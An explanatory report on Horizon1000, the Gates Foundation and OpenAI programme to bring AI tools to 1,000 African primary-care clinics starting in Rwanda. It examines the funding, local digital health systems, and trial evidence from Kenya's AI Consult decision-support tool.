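# Horizon1000: the Gates Foundation and OpenAI's programme for AI in African primary care

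## What is Horizon1000, and what have its partners promised?

Horizon1000 is a programme of the Gates Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The partners have committed $50 million in money, technology and technical help. Primary care is the first level of a health system, where patients go with common illnesses and staff refer harder cases to hospitals.

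OpenAI announced the programme in *Horizon 1000* (2026), a post on its website dated Tuesday 20 January 2026. Bill Gates gave the foundation's version in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, which The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates 50m AI healthcare initiative* dates to Wednesday 21 January. Gates also presented the programme that day on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The other panellists were Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, and Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, according to Umutesi's *Why Bill Gates, OpenAI chose Rwanda for $50m AI healthcare initiative*.

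### The partners and their roles

The Gates Foundation, chaired by Bill Gates, works to reduce disease and poverty, mainly by funding others. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) puts the foundation's support in 2024 at more than $8 billion. The foundation's *AI for Equity* page describes its AI work as a joint effort with governments in health, education and agriculture, and lists Horizon1000 alongside a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

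OpenAI develops large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT. They are trained on text and can answer questions and summarise or draft documents. The company had already released a health product, ChatGPT Health, a few weeks before the Davos meeting (GeekWire, 2026).

Zawya (2026) reported that OpenAI is to supply the technology and expertise, while the foundation oversees implementation together with African governments. Governments run the clinics. OpenAI presented the programme as support for "leaders in African countries", and Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* called it country-led, which is slightly at odds with the foundation's role in overseeing the work. The announcements leave open who makes the final decision on which tool goes into a clinic.

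Neither OpenAI nor Gates named a product. The partners planned to work out with African leaders how best to use the technology, according to Reuters' *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026). OpenAI used the word "pilot".

### What the $50 million consists of

OpenAI and Gates both described the commitment as $50 million "in funding, technology, and technical support". So the sum is partly money and partly help in kind, presumably the use of OpenAI's models and the time of people who can build with them.

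Press reports differ from OpenAI's and Gates's own posts on two details. GeekWire and Devex both wrote "up to $50 million", which would make the figure a ceiling, but OpenAI and Gates did not use "up to". The similar phrasing in the two reports suggests a common press text. The Associated Press, in a report carried by iAfrica and in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026), also described joint funding "over two years". OpenAI and Gates gave no schedule for the spending, only a goal of reaching the clinics by 2028. The two timelines are consistent if "by 2028" means January 2028, two years after the launch, but it can also mean the end of that year, almost three years after the launch.

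The partners have not published how much of the $50 million is cash and how much is help in kind, or how much the foundation and OpenAI are each contributing. allAfrica's July 2026 list of Gates-funded projects, published six months into the programme, gave the same sum and target as in January and still no breakdown. The list has a separate entry for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, to which the foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years, so that money should not also be counted as part of the $50 million.

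Spread evenly over 1,000 clinics, $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, or $25,000 a year over two years and about $17,000 a year over three. The amount each clinic receives in cash depends on the unstated split between cash and in-kind support. If $40 million of the total is access to OpenAI's models and its engineers' time, the cash comes to $10,000 per clinic, and with the proportions reversed it comes to $40,000. A clinic can use cash to buy tablets, a data connection, a solar panel or days of training, but free use of a language model provides none of these. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Sands told the Davos audience that many African primary-care facilities lack an internet connection and some lack power.

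Two further problems affect the average. First, help in kind has no obvious price, so a company that gives away the use of its software can count the gift at list price, which may be well above what it costs the company to provide. Second, much of the work is done outside the clinics and costs roughly the same for 50 clinics as for 500. Someone has to adapt a tool to national treatment guidelines, translate it, test it, and connect it to the electronic medical record, the software a clinic uses to record each patient's visits, test results and treatment.

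Horizon1000's $50 million is small by the foundation's standards, at well under one per cent of what it gave in 2024. Gates told the Davos panel that the sum was "just the beginning". In September 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, with about 40% of that for health, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). The health share would be about $400 million, at least eight times the foundation's contribution to Horizon1000. It is unclear from the report whether the $1 billion includes Horizon1000.

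### Why the partners say clinics need AI

The partners' case for Horizon1000 starts with a shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI put the shortfall at about 5.6 million. Gates put it at nearly 6 million and called it "a gap so large" that no realistic amount of hiring and training will close it in the foreseeable future. The two numbers are probably one estimate, rounded differently. Both partners wrote about the shortfall in the present tense, but *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa* (Barrie, 2026) described the figure of around 6 million as a research estimate for 2030 that already allows for expected growth in the workforce. The figure is therefore safer to read as a projection than as a count of current vacancies.

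Gates wrote that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends about four. He said the country would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace, which implies adding about one worker per 60,000 people each year. But Cullinan reported from Davos that Rwanda had set a goal two years earlier of quadrupling its health workforce in four years, and had almost done so already. Both statements can be true only if they count different things, such as working staff in one case and trainees in the other, or if the 180-year estimate uses a rate from before the hiring drive. Gates didn't explain how he calculated the 180 years, so that estimate deserves less weight than his ratio.

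Shortage is only part of the case, because patients who do reach a clinic may get poor care there. Gates cited a WHO estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries, not counting people who never reach care. The estimate covers poorer countries worldwide, not just those in sub-Saharan Africa, and includes deaths in which poor care was one factor among others. Some poor care results from missing drugs or equipment, which software does not supply, so the estimate doesn't measure how many lives better software could save.

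Global development assistance for health also fell by just under 27% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gates Foundation estimate reported by Reuters. The United States began the cuts early in 2025, and Britain and Germany followed. In December, Gates called the cuts a contributing cause of the first rise in preventable child deaths this century, Cyprus Mail reported. In Davos he said that with AI "we can get back on track". *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) called the idea that AI can make up for lost aid untested. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, later said that AI cannot do this, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026).

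The partners' combined argument is that staff numbers cannot rise fast enough and aid will not fill the gap, so each worker has to manage more patients and treat them better. There is good evidence of the staff shortage and the aid cuts, but it does not by itself show that a language model is the remedy, and neither announcement cited a trial showing that it is.

### The aims, and the one number

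Most of the partners' hopes concern daily work in clinics. OpenAI wrote that AI tools can help health workers find their way through complex guidelines and can reduce administrative work. Help with guidelines is called clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health worker on diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to that worker. GeekWire listed the uses as patient intake, triage (sorting patients by urgency), follow-up, referrals and trusted medical information in local languages, and reported that the partners would align the tools with national clinical guidelines. Gates wrote in his post that the tools will "support health workers, not replace them".

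He also wants the tools in communities and in people's homes. He told Reuters that the programme would probably focus on pregnant women and HIV patients, giving them advice before they came to the clinic, especially when they and the staff speak different languages. In Davos he described a free "health advisor" for everyone in Africa, which would summarise the patient's conversation for the clinic so that nobody has to fill in forms or repeat the story. This differs from decision support in the consulting room, where a nurse can overrule a poor suggestion. Patients at home would have nobody to check the advice until they visited a clinic, and some may not go.

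Gates told the Davos panel that the goal was much higher quality and, "if possible", care twice as efficient as today. He told Reuters that a typical visit could be "about twice as fast". He presented both as hopes, without giving a baseline or defining efficiency. If efficiency did double, Rwanda's one worker per 1,000 people could do the work of two, still half of the recommended four. Even that gain would come only where the worker's time is what limits the clinic. Shorter consultations do little for a patient who is waiting for a laboratory result or a delivery of drugs.

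The only figure that an outsider could check later is the 1,000 clinics, and its meaning depends on the verb used with it. OpenAI and Gates both wrote of "reaching" the clinics and their surrounding communities, and OpenAI called the goal ambitious. Journalists have since used other verbs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*, wrote that the partners aim to "equip" 1,000 clinics. Devex described them as working in 1,000 clinics, and allAfrica's July list described them as deploying tools there. Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* gave the aim as supporting "up to 1,000", which makes the number a maximum instead of a goal.

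The partners' promise to reach clinics and "surrounding communities" can be read in several ways. On the loosest reading, they have reached a clinic once someone has installed the software and trained a nurse to use it, even if nobody opens it after the first month. A stricter test would be whether staff use the tool in most consultations, and still do a year later, when the outside trainers have gone. "Surrounding communities" is vaguer still. It could mean the people who consult an AI adviser at home, or everyone who lives near a participating clinic, which would be many times more people. The definition will matter more as the programme grows beyond its first 50 or so Rwandan clinics into Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, since a total across four health systems is meaningful only if all four count in the same way.

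The partners said they do not want to be judged by the number of clinics they reach. OpenAI promised to learn openly and to measure success "by what meaningfully improves care" for patients and health workers, and Capital FM reported a similar pledge about patient outcomes and the daily experience of staff. But the January announcements contain no list of outcomes, no starting values and no date for publishing results. As the promise stands, the partners could reach all 1,000 clinics without improving patient outcomes, or improve care in the clinics that took part while falling well short of that number.

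## What is being done in Rwanda, and how would the tools work in a clinic?

Rwanda's health ministry plans to test AI tools in more than 50 clinics as the first stage of Horizon1000. By early December 2026, more than ten months after the launch, there was no public sign that any clinic was using one. Any new tool will depend on digital health systems that Rwanda had already built for other purposes.

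### Why Rwanda, and what it already had

Capital FM attributed the choice of Rwanda to its record in digital health, its well-coordinated health system and its readiness to move AI from experiments into everyday care. Adegoke also cited the severe shortage of health workers and the government's enthusiasm for technology. Gates visited in July 2026 and praised the people who run the system because "they see what needs to improve, and they take action", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026). He noted that deaths of children under five had fallen from 59,000 to 16,000 since 2000.

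These strengths make Rwanda a good place to get a tool working, but they also make it harder to predict from Rwanda's results how the tool would perform in a country with poorer records and less coordinated clinics.

Most Rwandans first get care from a community health worker, a villager with short training who treats common illnesses and refers patients. Officials say there are roughly 60,000 of these workers. The junior health minister, Yvan Butera, said in September that more than 54,000 of them carry smartphones with an electronic medical record, according to allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths* (2026). The phones replace paper registers that captured only about 5% of the relevant patient data, The New Times reported.

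The next main level is the health centre, a public clinic staffed largely by nurses. Rwanda has about 500, and around 70% of them use an electronic medical record called eBuzima, according to *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* (2026) by Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation that helped the ministry redesign the software. The first version copied the old paper forms, while the redesigned one gives nurses a one-page summary of each patient and a list of those who need follow-up. Early prototypes with made-up data failed to hold nurses' attention, so the developers loaded real records from the nurses' own clinics. Nurses could lose interest in an AI tool in the same way if it has no access to patients' records. In the 150 or so health centres without eBuzima, a nurse would have to type in the patient's history or use the tool without it.

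Butera said the linked records had contributed to a 30% fall in maternal deaths over two years. Health centres were also using ultrasound to find high-risk pregnancies, and specialists were guiding district hospital doctors by video, so the records' share of that fall is unknown.

Data from all levels go to the National Health Intelligence Centre, which the government opened in Kigali in April 2025. Butera said he can see from his office where medicines have run out and where fevers are concentrated. The centre's AI lab works on predictions and on tools to support medical decisions. The ministry credits the centre with shorter waiting times and smoother ambulance dispatch, but allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026) gives no figures for either. The Gates Foundation is to help expand the centre's work on predicting outbreaks. This work would mainly help officials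 plan, so it should not count as progress towards AI tools for nurses.

In April 2025, nine months before Horizon1000, the foundation and the government also agreed to set up the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. According to Sugira (2025), in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*, the Rwanda Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosts the hub, which is meant to take AI tools that others have already tested and spread them in health, agriculture and education. The hub would be a natural way to bring Horizon1000's tools into clinics, but the partners have not announced a role for it in the programme.

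Rwanda is also hiring health workers under "4x4", its plan to quadruple the health workforce. Technology minister Paula Ingabire told the Davos panel that the new staff will need AI tools to deliver better care, Cullinan reported. Gates had presented AI mainly as an answer to hiring that cannot keep up, while Ingabire treats it more as equipment for people Rwanda is already recruiting. One of her aims is to give decision support to community health workers, about 70% of whose cases are malaria.

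### A child with fever: an illustration

The partners have not described a specific tool, so the following example applies the uses they have named to a three-year-old girl with a fever.

**At home.** The girl's mother describes the illness in Kinyarwanda to an AI adviser on a phone, including the girl's age, how long the fever has lasted and whether the girl is drinking. The software replies with advice, such as going to the clinic today, and writes a summary for the staff there, as Gates proposed in Davos. The mother decides whether to go. The most dangerous error is false reassurance, since no health worker sees the exchange. A mistranslated word or a missing question about convulsions could cause it. English is not widely spoken in Rwanda, and Audace Niyonkuru, head of the AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would pose "a serious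 barrier to effective care".

A mother whose child has a fever may well see a community health worker before going to a clinic. In Mwulire, a sector in Rwamagana District, these workers did up to 65% of malaria screenings and gave up to 82% of malaria treatments over six months, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026). The worker enters the malaria test result and any danger signs, the software suggests treatment or referral, and the worker decides. If the worker misreads the test, the suggestion will be wrong too. Because community health workers treat so much of the simple malaria, the children who reach a health centre are probably harder to diagnose than the average child with a fever.

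**Intake and triage.** At the health centre, a staff member takes the girl's temperature and weight. The software combines these with the mother's summary and any earlier records, and suggests how urgently the girl needs to be seen. A nurse decides who goes first. If the summary left out a convulsion and nobody asks again, a very sick child may wait in the queue. The software could also mark so many children as urgent that nurses start ignoring its warnings.

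**Advice to the nurse.** The nurse examines the girl and enters the findings. In one common design, the software finds the relevant passages in the national guidelines and gives them to a language model with the findings, and the model drafts a suggestion. If the malaria test is negative and the girl is breathing fast, the draft might list pneumonia as the likely cause and give an antibiotic dose for her weight. The nurse can accept, change or ignore the suggestion.

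The quality of the draft depends on the examination. If nobody counts the girl's breaths, the software is unlikely to suggest pneumonia. An outdated guideline or a mistyped weight can produce the wrong dose. Andrew Muhire, a senior official at the health ministry, told the Associated Press that the technology should strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it. That requires time, and a nurse with 40 patients waiting may be tempted to accept a fluent answer without checking it. Even a correct answer is of little use if the clinic has run out of the antibiotic.

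**Note-taking.** Gates described software that transcribes and summarises a visit and is already familiar to patients in rich countries. Here it would turn the conversation between nurse and mother into a draft entry for the girl's record, which the nurse corrects and approves. If staff keep records in English or French, the software has to translate as well as transcribe. The nurse can easily overlook an allergy missing from a tidy draft, and once the nurse approves the draft, the omission carries over into later summaries and AI suggestions.

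**Referral and follow-up.** If the girl needs hospital care, the software drafts a referral letter from her record. If she goes home, it adds a reminder to check on her. The nurse decides whether to refer her, and the family decides whether to take her there. The plan fails if the family has no transport, or if nobody is responsible for acting on the reminder.

eBuzima already does part of this last job. Resolve to Save Lives described a nurse who looked through her worklist and found a pregnant woman with a previous caesarean section who had missed her date for referral to hospital. The nurse referred her immediately. A list built from dates and risk factors can do this without a language model. A fair trial of Horizon1000's tools would therefore compare clinics using eBuzima and AI with clinics using eBuzima alone. A comparison with paper-based clinics would credit AI with gains that come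 from digital records.

Follow-up at home also depends on the clinic's software exchanging data with the community health worker's phone. In July, Resolve to Save Lives said there were plans to connect eBuzima with the community tools. In September, Butera said health centres could already open the community workers' records. The two systems may have been connected in between, or data may so far pass only from the community workers to the clinic.

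### Progress since January 2026

The Associated Press reported the figure of more than 50 clinics the day after the launch, but did not list the clinics or give a start date. An opinion piece in allAfrica that month described a first phase in "dozens of clinics".

Gates wrote in January that he looked forward to seeing health workers use some of the AI tools on his next visit to Africa. He visited Rwanda from 20 to 22 July, and on the first day he met community health workers and toured Mwulire Health Centre, a new clinic serving more than 37,000 people. allAfrica reported on the digital records for community health workers but did not mention an AI tool in use at the clinic. The next day he visited the National Health Intelligence Centre. On the third day he told an audience in Butaro that Rwanda was working with the foundation and AI providers "to explore how AI can strengthen the health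 system", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

The word "explore" suggests the work was at an early stage. The coverage of Gates's visit is weak evidence that no pilot was running, since one could have been under way in clinics he did not visit, though his tour was an obvious occasion to show it.

There has been little news since. The foundation's $1 billion AI commitment in September included clinical decision support, but allAfrica's report on it did not mention Horizon1000. In November the January post was still the only one about the programme on the foundation's main AI page. In early December the most recent stories in the foundation's *Artificial intelligence Archives* covered other subjects, such as AI-assisted ultrasound in Kenya.

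In these statements, neither the partners nor the ministry named the tool, the model behind it, the local organisations installing it or the clinics taking part, and they mentioned no specific contract or grant. Much work may be happening out of public view, because developers have to adapt and test software before a nurse can use it on patients. But there is no public evidence yet that the programme has reached any clinics.

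PATH, a global health organisation, announced a separate study in Rwanda (*New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*). It is easy to confuse with Horizon1000, but its results will not be the programme's.

### From 50 clinics to 1,000

Gates said in Davos that the programme would later move to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, but Capital FM called Kenya only a potential candidate for a later phase. There is no sign yet that work has begun in any of the three countries.

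The foundation has other AI projects in these countries. In September it announced a four-year, $25 million programme with the telecoms company MTN to reach 500,000 women in Nigeria with AI tools for maternal health (Gioino, 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*). It had also been discussing AI scaling hubs in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal since April 2025. These projects may make it easier to launch Horizon1000 there later, but their clinics and patients do not count towards its target.

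Rwanda has only about 500 health centres, so even if all of them joined, other countries would have to provide about 500 more clinics to reach 1,000. If only the 350 or so with eBuzima took part, other countries would have to provide about 650. The timetable is also tight. Even if all of the first 50 clinics were live today, the partners would have to add about 38 a month to reach 1,000 by the end of 2028, or more than 70 a month to reach it by January 2028.

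The partners could reach 1,000 faster by counting health posts, the small facilities below health centres. The ministry assessed more than 1,300 of them, and members of parliament noted that 128 were not operating, according to allAfrica's *Health Posts to Offer More Services, Officials Say* (2026). The remaining posts, almost 1,200, would be enough for Rwanda to pass 1,000 on its own. But a total made up largely of health posts would provide much less care than the same number of health centres. Patients with high blood pressure still have to go to a health centre for their medicine, so advice on treating the condition does little good at a post. About 200 posts are also in the wrong place, and some struggle to keep staff.

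### Power and internet

Peter Sands of the Global Fund warned in Davos about clinics without internet or power, but he was describing Africa as a whole. Ingabire told the same panel that Rwanda had extended internet access to about 97% of its population. Her figure is for people rather than clinics, and a clinic with a mobile signal in its area may still have no working router or no budget for data. The ministry's permanent secretary, Jean Marie Vianney Ndayizigiye, told a parliamentary committee in July that limited connectivity was affecting the use of technology at some health posts.

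A poor connection is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. The most capable language models run in distant data centres, so a nurse needs a working connection to ask them for advice. If the connection returns two hours later, the patient may have gone home. A delay matters less for note-taking, because a phone can store a recording and send it later. Smaller models can run on the phone itself, but their answers are usually less reliable.

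Sands also said that developing tools is easier than finding people "who can actually use them and make things happen". He urged the panel to start with problems that need solving instead of looking for uses for a tool.

The January announcements contain no specific commitment to pay for power or internet connections. Without one, the quickest way to reach 1,000 clinics is to choose those that already have both, which would leave out many of the places where care is worst.

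## Do tools like these improve care?

Horizon1000 has no published results yet, and its partners have not announced how they will evaluate it. The best evidence on similar tools comes from AI Consult, decision-support software that runs on OpenAI's models in the clinics of Penda Health, a private Kenyan provider. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI Consult improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that patients did any better.

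### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi see a clinical officer, a clinician with a three-year diploma who does much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The officer types up the visit in an electronic medical record. Each time they finish a main field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to a language model. The model also receives a summary of the relevant guidelines. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

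A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

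In the first version of Penda's tool, launched in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Because clinicians don't ask for help when they are wrong but confident, the second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically.

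### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the new version. A panel of 108 doctors, selected by OpenAI and including 29 from Kenya, rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

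These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevents a treatment error in one of every 14 visits, which implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. These absolute rates are rough, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

A bigger limitation is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to record more, and a fuller note can look like better care even when the patient gets the same treatment. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be chance.

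The gains also depended on management. In the first month treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could again be due to chance. Penda then appointed people in each clinic to promote the software, coached officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the software and the coaching campaign.

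Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked for harmful advice from the earlier version, in which clinicians clicked for advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 58% of those cases, while clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

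Part of the gap between 58% and 22% may come from how adoption was counted. In most of the cases that reviewers rated as major concerns, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left those notes unchanged was counted as adopting the harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice usually required a change.

### The randomised trial

The trial ran from April to July 2025 in all 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned from the tool's advice would still know it when treating patients without the tool.

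The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patients were in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Agweyu and colleagues reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which means the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with AI. Effects from 45% lower odds to 8% higher fit the data reasonably well, so the result is also compatible with the tool having no effect.

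The adjusted estimate favours AI even though the raw rates slightly favour the control group, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose that at a clinic with many serious cases, treatment fails for 4% of patients without AI and 3% with it. At a second clinic with milder cases, the rates are 1% and 0.8%. The failure rate is lower with AI at both clinics. But if three-quarters of the patients treated with AI attend the first clinic and three-quarters of those treated without it attend the second, the overall failure rate is about 2.5% with AI and 1.8% without.

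Adjusting for clinic and officer removes much of this distortion, so the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is a better guide than the raw rates. It still depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds, and the number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues chose its size to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for an advice tool. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the effect is real, five fewer per 1,000 would be worth having at this price. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer of PATH, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful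 difference.

Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. This result is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare ones.

### Notes, spending and time

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. In visits with AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. This supports the earlier OpenAI–Penda result, with Kenyan raters and a stronger research design, but the ratings are again based on written records.

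Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, more than the $0.04 that the model cost. Appropriate use of antibiotics did not change measurably, so officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main results.

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts separately. It rated about 92% of the model's responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases, which means that much of the tool's good advice did not reach patients.

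The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and visits with AI were very slightly longer overall. This does not support Gates's hope of visits that are twice as fast. AI Consult was unlikely to save time because it checks notes that the officer still has to type. Software that drafts the notes might save more time, as Jonathan Chen of Stanford University suggested to Michigan Public, but the trial did not test that.

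Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. An ethics committee approved the trial, but that is different from a regulator checking a product in everyday use. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues warned that companies often update their models and that performance can drift. They also doubted that developers would monitor performance continuously unless a regulator required it.

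### Questions from Rwandan health workers

The closest evidence from Rwanda comes from a test of written answers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, as did five language models. Senior doctors then scored about 500 sets of answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

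All five models outscored the clinicians. Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, averaging about 4.5, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The clinicians lost the most points for leaving out important information. Their answers were shorter, which a busy health worker might prefer, so the scoring probably favoured the models somewhat.

When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, gave unusable answers. These results are relevant to Audace Niyonkuru's warning about tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda. His company, Digital Umuganda, co-wrote the study and builds Kinyarwanda speech and translation software, so it has both expertise and an interest in the question.

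The study does not contradict Niyonkuru, who was objecting to tools that work only in English. It suggests that developers can avoid this problem by choosing the right model. But the test was easier than a real consultation. Health workers recorded their questions in quiet places, nurses rejected more than a fifth of them as unclear or incomplete, and linguists corrected the transcripts before the models received them. Niyonkuru also told the Associated Press that work on Kinyarwanda tools was under way, Africanews reported.

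A good written answer does not guarantee a healthier patient, because the result also depends on the health worker's examination, the supply of medicine and whether people follow the advice. Many common illnesses clear up without treatment, so a better decision may make no measurable difference two weeks later. The Penda trial fits this pattern, as treatment plans were clearly better but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

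### What it costs to run

At $0.04 a visit, a clinic with 30,000 visits a year, which is busy even by Penda's standards, would pay $1,200 a year for the model. Horizon1000 averages $50,000 per clinic, so access to the model is unlikely to be the main expense. The $0.04 does not cover connecting the software to the medical record, training staff, internet access or checking the advice.

Checking the model's answers could easily cost more than using the model. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors $9.17 for each set of answers they assessed. At that rate, reviewing one visit in every 100 would cost the same clinic about $2,750 a year.

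AI could do some of the checking more cheaply than doctors, but it is not yet a safe substitute for them. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models scored answers to the Rwandan questions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude-4.1-Opus, matched the doctors' judgement on only four of 11 criteria, and most of the models became less accurate in Kinyarwanda. None flagged demographic bias in any of the roughly 3,000 answers, although some doctors did. Newer models or more detailed instructions may narrow the gap.

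### Would the Kenyan results carry over?

Penda's clinics are private and urban, with on-site laboratories and pharmacies, reliable digital records and regular audits of care. A rural public health centre in Rwanda may have more errors to correct, and Agweyu and colleagues suggested that the tool could do more good where care starts from a lower standard. But an alert that recommends a laboratory test is useless if the clinic cannot do the test. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Horizon1000 would also need something like Penda's coaching, which is much harder to organise in 1,000 clinics across several countries than in 16 clinics under one management.

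GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. A newer one should miss fewer problems and give bad advice less often, so the trial probably understates what the technology can do today. But the panel considered most of GPT-4o's red alerts sound, and clinicians often did not follow them fully. A better model would change that only if its advice were more persuasive or easier to act on.

Clinicians might also lose skills if they rely on the tool for years. But early evidence from the 2025 study suggests that officers were learning to avoid mistakes, because the share of AI-group visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Testing this would require taking the tool away for a while to see how the officers perform, which neither the 2025 study nor the trial did.

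### Who paid for the studies, and what comes next

Both Horizon1000 partners have funded research on AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, so the results call for some caution. The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial and PATH sponsored it, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). PATH staff also co-wrote the safety review and both studies of the Rwandan questions, and GeekWire reported that PATH receives foundation money for AI work in health. The trial is still the most credible of these studies, because it had the strongest design and its published main result was probably not what its funder had hoped for.

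PATH's separate study in Rwanda is a "silent" trial. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations by community health workers in two districts. Software transcribes each conversation and translates it into English, and a language model decides whether the patient needs referral. A panel of doctors compares that decision with the health worker's. The workers never see the model's output, so the study can test its referral decisions on real conversations but cannot show whether it helps patients.

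PATH first expected results in September 2025, and the protocol later gave December 2025, but none appear to have been published yet. PATH had hoped to move on to a larger trial by the end of 2025.

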